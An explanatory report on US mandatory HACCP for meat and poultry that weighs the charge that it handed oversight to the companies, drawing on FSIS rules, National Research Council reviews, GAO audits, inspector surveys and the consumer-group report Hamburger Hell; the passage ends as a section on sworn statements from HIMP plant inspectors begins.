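# Mandatory HACCP and the charge that it handed food safety oversight to the regulated companies

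## How HACCP works and what critics said it gave away

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is a food safety method in which the company that makes the food works out what could go wrong in its own process, sets controls at the steps where they matter, and records whether the controls held. NASA scientists pioneered it to protect astronauts, according to *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, a critical history by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, and food companies began to use it in the early 1970s. The United States made it mandatory for seafood in 1997 and for meat and poultry in stages from January 1998.

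Unusually, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, keeps its own inspectors inside meat and poultry plants, which cannot legally run without them. Since the 1990s, inspectors' unions, consumer groups and government auditors have argued that under HACCP, company paperwork replaced checks those inspectors used to make. FSIS says the companies should have been responsible for safe food all along, and that the old system let them avoid that responsibility.

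### One control point, from the plan to the inspector

Chilling is a natural place for a control because a beef carcass leaves the slaughter line warm, and any bacteria the hide or gut left on its surface will multiply until the meat is cold.

FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) made the method compulsory. It requires each plant to start with a *hazard analysis*, which lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards "reasonably likely to occur", meaning those a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or could well happen without controls. One example is Salmonella growing on a warm carcass. The plant then names a *critical control point*, a step at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For Salmonella growing on a warm carcass, that step is the cooler.

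The next element is the *critical limit*, the measured value that the plant must meet at that step. In 1995 FSIS proposed a single standard that would have required every slaughter plant to chill carcass surfaces to 50°F within five hours and to 40°F within 24. It dropped the requirement from the final rule because it decided the numbers were too restrictive. The plant therefore chooses its own limit and keeps the scientific evidence that supports it. Suppose this plant adopts the numbers FSIS dropped.

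The plan must also set out the *monitoring*, meaning what the plant measures and how often. FSIS prefers continuous measurement but accepts checks frequent enough to show control. Suppose an employee checks at the fifth hour and finds a carcass at 54°F. The plan already contains the *corrective action*. The plant must find and remove the cause (perhaps an overloaded cooler), bring the step back under control, take measures to prevent a repeat, and make sure that no meat the lapse made unsafe reaches a customer. The plant decides what happens to that carcass, provided it follows its plan.

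The plant keeps dated *records* of all this, for one year for refrigerated meat and two years for frozen. *Verification* is the last element. Someone calibrates the thermometer, watches the employee take readings and reviews the log. Before the meat ships, someone other than the person who wrote the log checks it "where practicable" (a plant with one worker has no second person to do this). The company also has to validate the plan, using published science and data from its own floor to show that the controls work there, and reassess it every year. Under the current federal code, the establishment still conducts its own hazard analysis or hires someone to do it, and it validates and verifies its own plan.

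The FSIS inspector may never see that carcass at hour five. Afterwards, the inspector sees a plan, a temperature log and a note of what the plant did about the 54-degree reading. The inspector can compare the limit in the log with the limit in the plan, watch the employee take a reading, take a temperature in the cooler or send samples to an FSIS laboratory. If the plant misses a limit and then makes the promised correction, the system is working as its designers intended. Failing to correct a missed limit or to record a reading is a violation.

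Everything the inspector checks depends on the hazard analysis, which the company writes. The Consumer Federation of America reports that soon after HACCP took effect, some plants deliberately listed fewer hazards and control points, because inspectors could enforce only what the plan contained. FSIS responded by requiring at least one control point for every hazard and by asserting its right to see all records that bear on safety.

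### What FSIS did before 1996, and what the rule changed

Before HACCP, government inspectors relied mainly on sight, touch and smell, known as organoleptic inspection. *Food Safety* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, describes three inspectors at fixed stations in most chicken plants, where 91 birds went by each minute. Each inspector checked the outside, cavity and organs of a share of the birds, spending about two seconds on each. Hog plants had stations for the head, the organs and the finished carcass. Inspectors decided which animals to condemn, which to trim and which could go on.

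Away from the line, FSIS regulations set cooking times and temperatures for many products, and plants needed the agency's approval for their blueprints and equipment. But FSIS generally had no standard for bacteria on raw meat, and inspectors cannot see bacteria. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 in which 623 people fell ill and four children died. FSIS estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused up to 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. It proposed HACCP for the whole industry in February 1995 and published the final rule on July 25, 1996.

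Under that rule each plant writes its own HACCP plan, which FSIS verifies but no agency approves in advance. Consumer groups wanted companies to submit their plans for review before using them, because they saw no other way for the agency to know whether the plans were any good. Industry representatives opposed preapproval, and some also opposed letting inspectors suspend a plant over an invalid plan, arguing that "it should be assumed that the HACCP plan is valid". FSIS sided with industry on preapproval but kept its power to find a plan inadequate later. It said prior approval would contradict the roles "inherent in the HACCP philosophy", which is closer to a restatement of the policy than an argument for it. Preapproval also faced a practical obstacle. According to GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), FSIS had recognised from the start that its inspectors did not collectively have the skills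 to judge whether a plan was scientifically valid.

The rule also introduced two kinds of bacterial testing. Slaughter plants test for generic *E. coli*, common gut bacteria whose presence points to fecal contamination. FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996), a summary issued with the rule, describes the benchmarks for these tests as reference points, not enforceable limits, although a plant that fails to test can lose inspection. FSIS itself takes the samples for Salmonella testing and judges the results against a performance standard, a cap on the share of samples that may be positive. For ground beef the cap was five positives in a set of 53. The 1995 proposal had required the plants to test for Salmonella every day, so the final rule moved that work from the companies to the agency. But it left antimicrobial treatment of carcasses and chilling limits to each plant, though FSIS had meant to require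 both.

FSIS phased HACCP in by size of plant:

| Plant | Definition | HACCP applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 or more employees | January 26, 1998 |
| Small | 10 to 499 employees | January 25, 1999 |
| Very small | Fewer than 10 employees, or annual sales under $2.5 million | January 25, 2000 |

Large plants accounted for 75 percent of slaughter production, so most of the country's meat came under HACCP at the first compliance date. Written sanitation procedures and *E. coli* testing had already started in January 1997.

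The 1996 rule kept government inspectors on the slaughter line. About 2,000 commenters told FSIS that HACCP must not replace the federal examination of every carcass. FSIS agreed that it could not, because the law requires that examination, though it said it would review how inspectors did that work. In 2002 GAO counted about 7,500 federal inspectors, of whom some 3,400 worked on slaughter lines, examining carcasses much as before, and 4,100 oversaw HACCP. Accounts of this history often confuse the rule with a separate change, which gave company employees the job of sorting carcasses. The Department of Agriculture announced that change in 1997 and tested it in a pilot called the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP).

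The 1996 HACCP rule took inspectors out of decisions such as how to cook or cool meat and left them to check the company's control of those steps. The HIMP pilot took most inspectors away from the carcasses. Someone can object strongly to the pilot and still think the 1996 rule was an improvement, and many inspectors' complaints are easier to understand once it is clear which change they concern.

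### From a written record to a closed plant

An inspector who finds a HACCP violation fills in a noncompliance record, a form that describes the failure and on which the plant's management writes what it did at once and what it will do to prevent a repeat. If the plant does not correct the problem, or if a single violation is serious enough, FSIS can go further. GAO sets out the steps:

| Step | Who takes it | Effect |
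|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control action | Inspector | Holds product, rejects equipment, or slows or stops a line |
| Withholding | Inspector or district officials | Refuses the mark of inspection, so the plant cannot distribute the product |
| Suspension | District manager | Pulls inspectors from all or part of the plant, which stops production there |
| Abeyance | District manager | Puts the suspension on hold while the plant carries out a correction plan |
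| Withdrawal | FSIS administrator | Ends inspection, so the plant's products cannot enter interstate or foreign commerce |

Companies fear suspension because the inspection mandate bars them from production without inspectors. Suspension is also a blunt tool, so FSIS can hold it in abeyance to soften its effect. FSIS guidance recommended that no suspension stay in abeyance for more than 90 days.

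FSIS's enforcement steps do not include fines. Commenters on the 1995 proposal asked the agency to back a bill with civil penalties and protection for plant workers who report wrongdoing. FSIS replied that more authority would help in places but that it could run HACCP without it. It also said existing law gave it no power to write whistleblower protection into the rule. It relied instead on inspectors' daily access to HACCP records and on the fact that falsifying those records is a federal crime.

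Many companies feared that inspectors would shut plants over trivial defects in a HACCP plan. FSIS held back its proposed procedural rules for more discussion and said it would finish any necessary rulemaking before the first plants came under HACCP. The procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of Practice* (2021) date from November 1999, 22 months after large plants began operating under HACCP. They specify when FSIS must give notice before it withholds or suspends inspection and when it need not.

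Enforcement depends heavily on its lowest step, the inspectors' records. Under the HACCP regulations, repeated violations are a sign that a plant's whole system is inadequate, but someone has to decide that separate records describe the same failure. If inspectors do not write the records or do not connect them, there is no basis for the higher steps.

### FSIS's case for the change

FSIS began by arguing that, under the old rules, the line between its responsibilities and the industry's had blurred. Inspectors approved production decisions, and some plants relied on them to direct the correction of problems. If the inspector found nothing wrong, those plants assumed they could ship. A company that relies on inspectors this way has little reason to look for its own defects.

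FSIS had some evidence that government presence alone did not keep plants clean. Between September 1993 and February 1995, its reviewers made unannounced visits to 1,014 plants already under inspection, and sanitation accounted for more than 60 percent of the deficiencies they recorded. The reviews did not establish whether the same plants would do better writing their own controls.

The stronger argument for HACCP concerns bacteria. More inspectors on the line would not have found *E. coli* O157:H7, while limits on temperature or time work on organisms that nobody can see. FSIS also argued that detailed rules about methods keep plants from adopting better technology, and that fewer routine approvals would free inspectors for the riskiest parts of a plant. HACCP had wide support. The National Academy of Sciences and GAO had recommended it, the American Meat Institute had petitioned for a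 mandatory rule, and consumer groups backed the idea but disputed the details.

FSIS tied company plans to the Salmonella standards and wrote of the two that "neither is sufficient by itself". The plan let a company choose its methods, and the standard was supposed to hold it to a result. Many consumer groups tentatively supported the rule because FSIS assured them that the standards would be tough and regularly updated.

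### Four claims in one charge

"HACCP handed oversight to the companies" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that the law forbade the transfer. The federal meat and poultry inspection acts require government inspection of each carcass, and in June 2000 a federal appeals court held that the original pilot violated both acts by giving that task to plant employees. The claim is much weaker against the 1996 rule, which left the carcass inspectors in place.

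Another charge, that nobody checked the plans, is wrong as a description of the design. FSIS undertook to review each plan for conformity with the seven principles when the plant started up, and then to send special teams to join the plant's inspectors in regular in-depth reviews, including of the science. A new plant received only conditional inspection until it had validated its plan, for which it had 90 days. Auditors would have to determine whether the reviews took place and whether the reviewers could recognise a bad hazard analysis. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the plans and logs ordinarily stay at the plant as company property, and FSIS expected that some would count as trade secrets even when it held copies.

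Critics also claimed that violations had no consequences. On paper, they led to escalating enforcement. Whether they had consequences in practice depends on how often inspectors recorded violations, how often the same violations recurred, and how long suspended plants kept operating with their suspensions in abeyance. The 90-day guidance provides a benchmark for the last of these.

The hardest claim to test is that food became less safe. Testing it requires counts of contaminated meat and of sick people, and HACCP's effect is hard to separate from those of the seafood controls, egg-safety programs and new carcass-cleaning methods introduced around the same time. The Consumer Federation of America, which criticized how FSIS ran the program, accepts that the rule probably played some part in the fall in foodborne illness between 1996 and 2001. Raw meat faced almost no bacterial standard before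 1996, so HACCP could have made food safer even if the critics were right that checking was thin and enforcement weak.

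## Laboratory and plant studies: what sight, touch and smell can detect

Whether FSIS gave away anything of value depends on how much protection the old inspection provided. It provided very little against bacteria, as scientific reviews since the late 1970s have largely agreed. The same reviews give much weaker support to the remedy FSIS tried, which was to have company employees take over carcass sorting on the slaughter line.

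### What an inspector can find in two seconds

Congress passed the main meat inspection law in 1906, when many people still believed that disease bred in filth, and inspectors tried to keep sick animals and dirty meat out of the shops. Poultry inspection later followed the same model. *Poultry Inspection in the United States* (1987), a history by a committee of the National Research Council, describes the routine. The inspector used the right hand to feel down a leg for bone disease, open the body cavity and turn the bird, while using the left to feel the liver and grasp the spleen. The inspector had two or three seconds to do this and decide whether to pass the bird, have a plant employee trim it, set it aside for a veterinarian or condemn it. Inspectors examined more than 4.7 billion birds in the 1984 fiscal year.

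That routine cannot detect Salmonella or Campylobacter, the human pathogens most common on chicken. An infected flock can look healthy. Hens can pass Salmonella to chicks through the egg, and contaminated feed can bring it into the growing house, where it can spread unnoticed. Cattle carry *E. coli* O157:H7 in the gut without falling ill. The bacteria reach the meat during slaughter, when feces from the hide or a torn intestine touch the carcass, and a smear too small to see is enough to contaminate it.

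Another chapter by the same committee, *Application of the Model to the Current FSIS Inspection System*, reports surveys of 15 federally inspected plants, where an inspector had to examine every carcass. Laboratories found Salmonella on 28.6 percent of ready-to-sell young chickens in 1967, 36.9 percent in 1979 and 35 percent between 1982 and 1984. Other surveys found large numbers of fecal bacteria on chickens that looked clean.

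These figures measure how often Salmonella got past the inspectors. The law required inspection of virtually all poultry on sale, and the surveys had no uninspected plants for comparison, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many birds would have carried Salmonella without inspectors.

Much of what inspectors did remove had little to do with food poisoning. In its 1995 proposal, FSIS cited its own 1978 report, which found that little of the carcass examination was necessary to protect public health, because animals had become healthier. Inspectors went on removing tumors, lesions and bruises that consumers did not want to see. For its later HIMP pilot, FSIS sorted chicken defects into seven categories. *The HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project* (2002), a US government paper for a forum of food regulators run by two United Nations agencies, lists them. Only two counted as food safety: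 feces on the carcass, and septicemia or toxemia (bacteria or their poisons in the bird's blood). The other five covered defects such as inflamed air sacs, tumors, broken bones, feathers, partly digested food and scraps of gut.

FSIS drew those lines for a pilot it hoped to make permanent, so they deserve some suspicion. *The Hard Truth About Authentic Modernization of Poultry Inspection*, a 2014 opinion piece in Food Safety News, accepts that statistical methods should replace sight and touch, but objects that FSIS reclassified diseased birds as a quality issue even when the disease involved dangerous bacteria such as *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The *Executive Summary* of the National Research Council's 1987 report concluded that most organisms that sicken poultry do not appear to infect people, but that some may, and it called for more data.

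### Feeling and cutting the carcass

FSIS ran trials of faster inspection methods from the 1970s on, and these are the closest the Academy reports come to measuring what inspectors detect. In one method, which FSIS adopted in 1979, three inspectors divided the work. One checked the outside of each bird with the help of a mirror, and the other two took alternate birds and examined the inside with fewer hand movements. Field tests found this method as effective as the old routine at identifying the abnormalities under study. In another method, a machine opened the carcass and the inspector examined it only by sight. Early tests found it less effective, and FSIS did not adopt it. The results reported by the National Research Council compare one method with another but don't include the rate at which either found diseased birds. They also cover only visible abnormalities, not bacteria.

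An inspector who handles one bird after another can also carry bacteria between them, and the National Academies chapter concluded that any form of manual inspection offers ample opportunity for this. The committee inferred this from how inspectors work and did not give a measured rate of spread. It also complained that hardly anyone had evaluated how inspection methods affect fecal contamination. The automatic machines that remove the intestines were another source of contamination, because they often malfunctioned and tore them. It is therefore plausible that palpation spreads bacteria, but the evidence in the 1987 report does not show how much this matters.

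A review of carcass inspection published by Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry body, sensibly held that inspection should not itself add to the hazards on a carcass. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, applied much the same principle to pigs in 2011. It advised inspectors to stop routinely feeling and cutting normal pigs, because it judged the risk of spreading bacteria greater than the risk of missing the conditions those techniques find. FSIS had judged its look-only design by the number of abnormalities inspectors found, while EFSA weighed the benefit of finding them against the contamination it could cause. By EFSA's test, looking without touching can be safer even if it misses more abnormalities.

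Commission Regulation 219/2014 made visual inspection routine for pigs in the EU from June 2014 and kept palpation and cutting for animals whose records or appearance suggest a problem. The regulation changed the inspection method, but officials still carry out the inspections.

EFSA also reviewed poultry inspection. According to WATTAgNet's *EU Recommends Poultry Meat Inspection Improvements*, it named Campylobacter, Salmonella and bacteria with genes for resistance to important antibiotics as the main hazards, and proposed basing controls on risk and having farms share more information with slaughterhouses. Food Quality & Safety's *Traditional Poultry Meat Inspection Doesn't Address Biggest Public Health Threats* credits traditional inspection with finding bruised birds and tumors and protecting animal health and welfare, but not with finding pathogens. The EU eventually moved closer to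 the American approach for poultry. Under 2019 rules, authorities may examine only a sample of each flock if the slaughterhouse has a good record and a system, acceptable to the official veterinarian, for removing abnormal birds.

### The Academy's reviews

In the early 1980s FSIS asked the National Research Council to examine the scientific basis of inspection. The council's committee reported in *Meat and Poultry Inspection* (1985) that it had found no full statement of what inspection was meant to achieve, no systematic data on contaminants and no complete analysis of the health benefits. It could not tell from existing data whether inspection protected the public, but it thought the faster methods FSIS had introduced between 1979 and 1983 were unlikely to reduce protection.

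That committee also considered whether plant employees should inspect chickens while government inspectors monitored their work. FSIS was testing such a system in 1985. Five company inspectors worked on each line, and a government inspector examined birds to set the standard for them. A computer compared the company inspectors' decisions with the government inspector's and set off lights and alarms when a company inspector's performance looked doubtful. A second government inspector stood at the end of the line, where 182 birds went by each minute, or about three a second. FSIS claimed that this final check satisfied the legal duty to inspect every bird.

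The committee declined to recommend the change, writing that "no such change should be recommended until a detailed risk analysis" had compared the two approaches and shown that public health would not suffer. The committee was not hostile to HACCP, to which its report gave a whole chapter, but it wanted proof that the replacement worked before FSIS displaced the inspectors.

FSIS responded by paying for a second study, the National Research Council's *The Basis for a Risk-Assessment Approach* (1987). Its committee met five times, visited two poultry plants and heard from producers, federal veterinarians, consumer representatives and an inspectors' union. The committee ran no experiments and had essentially the same data as the first study. It mainly produced a method for tracing hazards from the farm to the kitchen.

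The 1987 committee was harsher about the old system. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, it found that inspection did not significantly reduce the bacteria on chickens that make people ill, and was not designed to. It did not say that inspection had no health benefit, because it lacked the information to judge that. It urged FSIS to prepare to move away from examining every bird and to build a wider program around prevention and random sampling. It also wanted plants to monitor the steps where bacteria get in, preferably under HACCP, and better surveillance of human illness so that researchers could compare illness with methods of inspection.

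In 2003 a third committee's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Criteria and Performance Standards to Control Hazards in Meat and Poultry*, agreed that carcass-by-carcass inspection is "ineffective from a food safety perspective". It said HIMP might become a useful model but called an evaluation premature because FSIS had not finished collecting the data. People who cite the report in favor of the pilot therefore have good support for their criticism of the old system but much weaker support for the new one.

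The comparative risk analysis that the 1985 committee asked for proved difficult. In 2006, FSIS produced a draft model that compared risk-based inspection with other inspection. In the *Poultry Slaughter RA Peer Review* (2008), a reviewer found shortcomings in the approach that made it less suitable for use. The reply conceded that the first version had used a small sample collected over a short period. The modelers refitted it with Salmonella results from 154 chicken plants, which addressed the sample size but not the objection to the approach.

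### What the old inspection may still have been good for

Defenders of the inspectors reply that visible feces indicates pathogens, so an inspector who removes it is removing bacteria. *Food Safety and Inspection*, a federal summary of the HACCP rule, describes fecal contamination as the main route by which harmful bacteria reach meat, and the 1987 committee named feces as a primary source of the bacteria on chickens. Visible feces is therefore good evidence of bacteria, but a bird that looks clean may still carry plenty.

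Data from HIMP support the same conclusion. Hargis, Curtis and colleagues, in *Review of the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, which FSIS commissioned in 2002, found that visible feces and generic *E. coli* both fell sharply in pilot plants while Salmonella did not. They considered the Salmonella figures inconclusive because each plant's samples covered only six weeks and infection in flocks varies with the season. They also noted that the bacteria arrive with the birds, so a cleaner plant can still receive a badly infected flock. Feces should be removed from carcasses, but their absence is a poor measure of safety.

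Inspectors also catch septicemia, though how many illnesses this prevents is unknown. FSIS treats it as a food safety condition with zero tolerance even under the pilot, so the agency accepts that people can find some hazards by looking. Along with septicemia, FSIS listed salmonellosis and cysticercosis (tapeworm larvae in the muscle) among the diseases for which inspectors removed animals because of the risk to people.

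The strongest reason to inspect every carcass is to find notifiable diseases, which farmers and veterinarians must report to the authorities. Random sampling works well for estimating a common problem but is likely to miss a single infected animal. Finding these diseases mainly benefits farmers and exporters, but that is still a valid reason to inspect. Federal meat inspection began in 1890 because European countries had questioned the safety of American beef. The Academy committees were asked about human health, so their conclusion that bird-by-bird inspection does little to protect it does not count against this benefit. FSIS seems to have recognized the value of finding these diseases, since it limited the pilot to young, healthy, uniform animals and said it did not plan to extend it to classes with more complicated diseases.

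None of the reviews measured deterrence, the idea that a plant behaves better when an inspector is present. The 1987 committee assumed some such effect, because it expected its own sampling plan to "exert pressure on poultry processors". It also observed that growers had strong reasons to withhold information about their flocks and that plant staff were not very forthcoming about problems. However, FSIS's unannounced reviews in the 1990s showed that an inspector's presence did not by itself keep plants clean, though they did not show how much worse the plants would have been without one. Even if inspectors do deter violations, they may not need to stand on the line, since an inspector who can turn up anywhere in the plant might deter more.

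### Who should look for the bacteria

If nobody can see Salmonella, moving the sorting job from government inspectors to company employees does nothing to control it. The studies undermine the main health argument for having the government sort carcasses, but they don't support having companies do it instead. To make that case, FSIS also had to argue that inspectors freed from the line would spend their time on something more useful. That may well be right, but it depends on staffing, training and enforcement, so no laboratory study of carcasses can settle it.

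Government testing for bacteria, another possible remedy, was an old idea. In September 1976 the agency hired the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton to find cheaper ways to inspect. The firm's study recommended that companies take over more quality control and that the agency set bacterial criteria for finished products. Some inspectors and consumer groups called the shift in roles an abdication, and industry objected to the likely cost. The agency pursued only some of the recommendations, including a voluntary program, begun in 1980, in which inspectors at processing plants relied on company production records, backed by their own observations. It did not set general bacterial standards for raw meat until 1996.

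The 1987 committee outlined how government sampling could work. A random number generator, independent of the plant's own quality control, would pick perhaps one bird in 500, or one in 5,000 at a plant with a good record. Inspectors would examine those birds far more thoroughly than they could on the line. They would then choose a random subset for bacterial and chemical tests at the plant and send some of that subset to a central laboratory.

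Suppose a plant kills 60,000 birds a day. At two seconds a bird, examining all of them takes about 33 hours of inspectors' time and gives no information about Salmonella, the main hazard. Sampling one bird in 500 gives 120 birds, and testing one in 20 of those for Salmonella means six tests a day. If 35 percent of birds carry Salmonella, as in the surveys of the early 1980s, and the test is accurate, the chance that at least one of the six tests positive is 1 − 0.65⁶, or about 92 percent.

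One stated purpose of the plan was to make sure that inspection by the plant did not deteriorate, so the committee evidently expected plants to do some checking themselves. The plan's safeguard was a sample that the company could not choose and laboratory tests that did not depend on eyesight.

Testing has serious limits. If a pathogen is on one carcass in a thousand, six samples a day will find it on fewer than 1 percent of days. The 1987 committee also thought it was too early to set pass-or-fail bacterial limits for raw poultry, because the data to justify them did not exist. The 2003 committee added that results often arrive after people have eaten the meat, so testing measures a plant's performance but prevents little. These are good reasons to require companies to control their processes, as HACCP does, but not to move the sorting of carcasses to company employees.

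FSIS acted against bacteria before HACCP took effect. In 1994 its administrator, Michael Taylor, announced that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 as adulterated, so that companies could not knowingly sell it. The policy did not depend on a company's hazard analysis or on who sorted the carcasses. A Texas processor challenged it in court and lost. The Consumer Federation of America reports that FSIS greatly increased its testing and that the industry invested heavily over the following decade to reduce the pathogen.

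In 1994, GAO called for risk-based inspection combined with bacterial monitoring, and noted that some plants with testing programs had used the results to find and fix problems. Consumer groups wanted both plants and government inspectors to test, while much of the industry opposed mandatory Salmonella testing and preferred to test for generic *E. coli*. Under the 1996 rule, FSIS took its own Salmonella samples, which was part of what the consumer groups had asked for. The rule kept government inspectors on the slaughter line, so bacterial testing could be introduced without removing them.

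## Testimony and surveys from inspectors and consumer groups

Under HACCP, inspectors complained mostly about contamination they could see. They described feces, grease and meat that had fallen on the floor, and said they could no longer order a plant to remove contamination on the spot. Their union, the National Joint Council of Food Inspection Locals, joked that HACCP stood for "Have a Cup of Coffee and Pray".

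The fullest account of their case is Nestor and Hauter's *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat?* (2000), better known as *The Jungle 2000* after Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the packing houses. Felicia Nestor worked for the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, and Wenonah Hauter for Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader. They quote a July 1996 White House press briefing at which Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman promised that inspectors would continue to look, smell, feel and touch, with scientific standards added.

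The union thought FSIS had broken that promise. Keller's early 1999 trade article, *HACCP program brings mixed reviews*, quotes Randy Wurtele, president of the union's western council, complaining that FSIS was using HACCP to replace regulations and that a plan with a single control point would satisfy the rules. An FSIS spokesperson answered, "This isn't self-policing", saying the agency still took samples and had inspectors in the plants every day. Both could be right, since inspectors can be in a plant every day and still have less power to act.

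### "Let the system work"

Before HACCP, an inspector who found contaminated meat in a processing plant could make the company trim it or throw it away at once. Nestor and Hauter write that under HACCP, catching contamination became the company's job, and FSIS trainers told inspectors to "let the system work". An inspector who saw feces on beef moving toward a grinder had to wait until the meat had passed every control point in the company's plan. By then the grinder might have spread the feces until nobody could see it. At one large plant, an inspector who wanted to check the meat had to guess which of more than 40,000 sealed boxes held it and ask the company to open them.

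FSIS gave the instruction because it wanted companies to stop relying on inspectors, and an inspector who pulls out every dirty piece never learns whether the company would have caught it. But leaving dirty pieces in place tests the company only if someone later checks whether it caught them. Of the 336 inspectors who were allowed to check, 224 said they didn't have time.

In a survey, inspectors reported spending five times as long on paperwork as they had before HACCP, and a third as long examining meat. The survey also asked how often contamination they had seen themselves appeared in the company's records. Of the 379 who replied, 177 said a quarter of the time or less, and 32 said always. The records were therefore a poor guide to what had happened on the line, though a missing entry doesn't prove that dirty meat left the plant, because workers may have trimmed it without writing anything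 down.

Companies also ran their own tests for generic *E. coli*. No rule stopped a plant from taking extra samples and reporting only the good ones. Of 277 inspectors, 148 said they saw a summary but never the laboratory results. One inspector found values whited out and new ones written in, which the plant called a mistake.

Inspectors were also unsure when they could intervene. FSIS had set up a Technical Service Center in Omaha to settle such questions, but 116 of 373 inspectors knew of cases in which it had given conflicting instructions, and one wrote that its only answer was "What do you think?" When the survey team called the center in August 2000 to ask how HACCP applied in slaughter plants, two officers gave nearly opposite answers. In addition, 80 of 432 inspectors said their supervisors had warned them that a particular action could lead the company to sue them personally. An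 inspector who has been warned this way and has no clear rule to cite will probably not stop the line.

### Who answered the survey

The Government Accountability Project wrote the 114 questions, drawing on complaints that whistleblowers had brought to it. In mid-1999 the union's regional presidents distributed about 2,340 copies, some with letters urging members to show how important their jobs were. The project got 550 back and dropped 99 from people who lacked HACCP training or did not work in a HACCP plant. That left 451, or 19 percent of the copies sent. Half the inspectors asked in the union's southern region gave usable answers, compared with fewer than 4 percent in its mid-Atlantic region.

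The covering letter also told inspectors short of time to focus on the issues that worried them most. The number of answers therefore varies by question, and inspectors with something to report were probably more likely to answer.

| What inspectors reported | Yes | Answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let contamination pass that they would have acted on before HACCP | 210 | 327 | 64% |
| Had orders to check further down the line for contamination they could not have removed | 197 | 391 | 50% |
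| Could not generally enforce the law as well as before | 344 | 426 | 81% |
| Found contamination for which the plant had no control point | 204 | 362 | 56% |
| Suspected false company records but could not pursue the matter | 219 | 277 | 79% |
| Supported HACCP as an addition to continuous inspection | 342 | 415 | 82% |
| Supported HACCP as a substitute for it | 34 | 423 | 8% |

(Nestor and Hauter misprint a few percentages, giving 125 of 302 as 33 percent when it is 41, so the shares here come from the counts.)

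These shares don't reliably show what inspectors in general thought, and Nestor and Hauter "make no claim" that they do. The counts are more useful because even if every nonrespondent would have answered no, the 210 who let contamination pass would still be 9 percent of those asked. Feces is the contaminant on the survey's list that matters most for health, and 62 inspectors said they let it pass daily or weekly. That is a lot given that FSIS claimed zero tolerance for feces, though the survey can't show how often the company caught it later.

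The report's summary is less careful than its detailed results, stating that 206 inspectors let contamination through daily or weekly. In the detailed results, 206 is the number who named at least one contaminant, and more than a third of those who named oil or grease did not report it that often.

### More inspectors or tougher standards

Few of the survey's respondents objected to HACCP itself. They wanted it used alongside the old inspection, though their jobs depended on that inspection, which may have influenced their answers.

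The Government Accountability Project and Public Citizen took the same position. Both had backed HACCP before 1996, provided that it supplemented continuous inspection and included bacterial testing. By 2000 they wanted the government to decide whether each carcass passed, sanitation checks to resume before each day's production, and inspectors to have authority to order contamination removed at any point. They also objected to chemical rinses, because a plant could pass its Salmonella tests by sterilizing feces it should have kept off the meat.

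Other consumer groups gave more weight to bacterial results and to what FSIS did about them. The Consumer Federation of America concluded in 2015 that the program had benefited public health, but that gaps in it and a legal challenge had limited further progress. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a nutrition and food safety group, was among those asking the government to test more beef for *E. coli* O157:H7. CSPI's *USDA urged to test more beef for deadly bacteria* puts federal testing at about 7,000 random samples of ground beef a year. CSPI and its allies wanted the government to test carcasses and trimmings as well, to give slaughterhouses a reason to adopt new safety measures.

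Nestor and Hauter listed Carol Tucker Foreman, by then at the Consumer Federation of America, among the meat industry's allies on privatizing inspection. They cited a 1995 speech in which she said the idea "may have merit", though consumer groups were unlikely to endorse it, and noted that her consulting firm had worked for the industry.

The groups that wanted tougher standards had the better argument on bacteria, because an inspector with all the old powers would still miss Salmonella. But their approach depended on FSIS testing properly and acting on the results.

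### What FSIS did with its own records

In November 1999 the Government Accountability Project published an analysis of FSIS's 1998 database of violations. About 70 plants each had 60 to 524 citations for HACCP food safety failures, and FSIS had investigated a possible pattern at relatively few of them. According to Nestor and Hauter, the agency later acknowledged the problem and announced conferences for supervisors.

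The two groups then examined Salmonella tests on ground beef from January 1998 to October 2001 in their report *Hamburger Hell*. Public Citizen's *Government's Ground Beef Testing Program Leaves Consumers Vulnerable to Dangerous Bacteria* (2002) gives the report's main findings. FSIS was supposed to take each set of 53 samples on consecutive production days. At large plants, fewer than 40 percent of completed sets took 84 days or less, and some took nearly a year. In all, 77 plants failed at least one set.

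A plant failed once six samples tested positive, whatever the remaining samples showed, but FSIS took all 53 before it required any correction. CBS News' *Beefing About Meat Safety* describes a Texas plant where 16 weeks passed after the sixth positive, and by the end 25 of the 53 samples were positive. FSIS originally had a three-strikes policy. Under a 2001 directive, if a plant had failed twice and FSIS expected a third failure, the agency waited until the plant looked likely to pass before it began another set.

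The report's claim that FSIS had let 218 million pounds of "potentially contaminated" beef reach the market was less well supported. The figure covers 121 weeks of delay at large plants, or 1.8 million pounds a week. That looks like the plants' whole output, though even in Texas fewer than half the samples were positive. The groups also pointed to a Colorado plant, linked to an *E. coli* outbreak in 2000, that FSIS had sampled only three times in two years. More Salmonella samples might have exposed poor hygiene there, but they would not have detected *E. coli*.

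A department spokesman told Mitchell (2002, *USDA accused of allowing tainted beef*) that gaps in testing were not unusual, because plants stop grinding, change their procedures or upgrade. That explains why a set of tests might take a long time, but not the wait after a sixth positive. He also said the department did notify plants whose samples repeatedly tested positive, which contradicts the groups' account. Elsa Murano, the undersecretary for food safety, pointed to falling contamination. The department's figures showed that the share of ground beef samples testing positive fell from 6.4 percent in 1998 to 2.8 percent in 2001. Nestor objected that the department had counted too many results from very small plants with the best records. Industry officials credited better plant sanitation for the decline and called the standards unscientific.

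*Hamburger Hell* is stronger evidence than the survey because it relies on government test records, so the union's interest in jobs matters much less. Those records were hard to get, and a Food and Water Watch official complained to *Food Quality & Safety* that the department had never published the names of plants that failed the Salmonella standards.

### Sworn statements from inside the plants

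Starting in 2012, the Government Accountability Project published sworn statements from inspectors in the HIMP pilot plants, where company sorters had taken over much of the work on the line.

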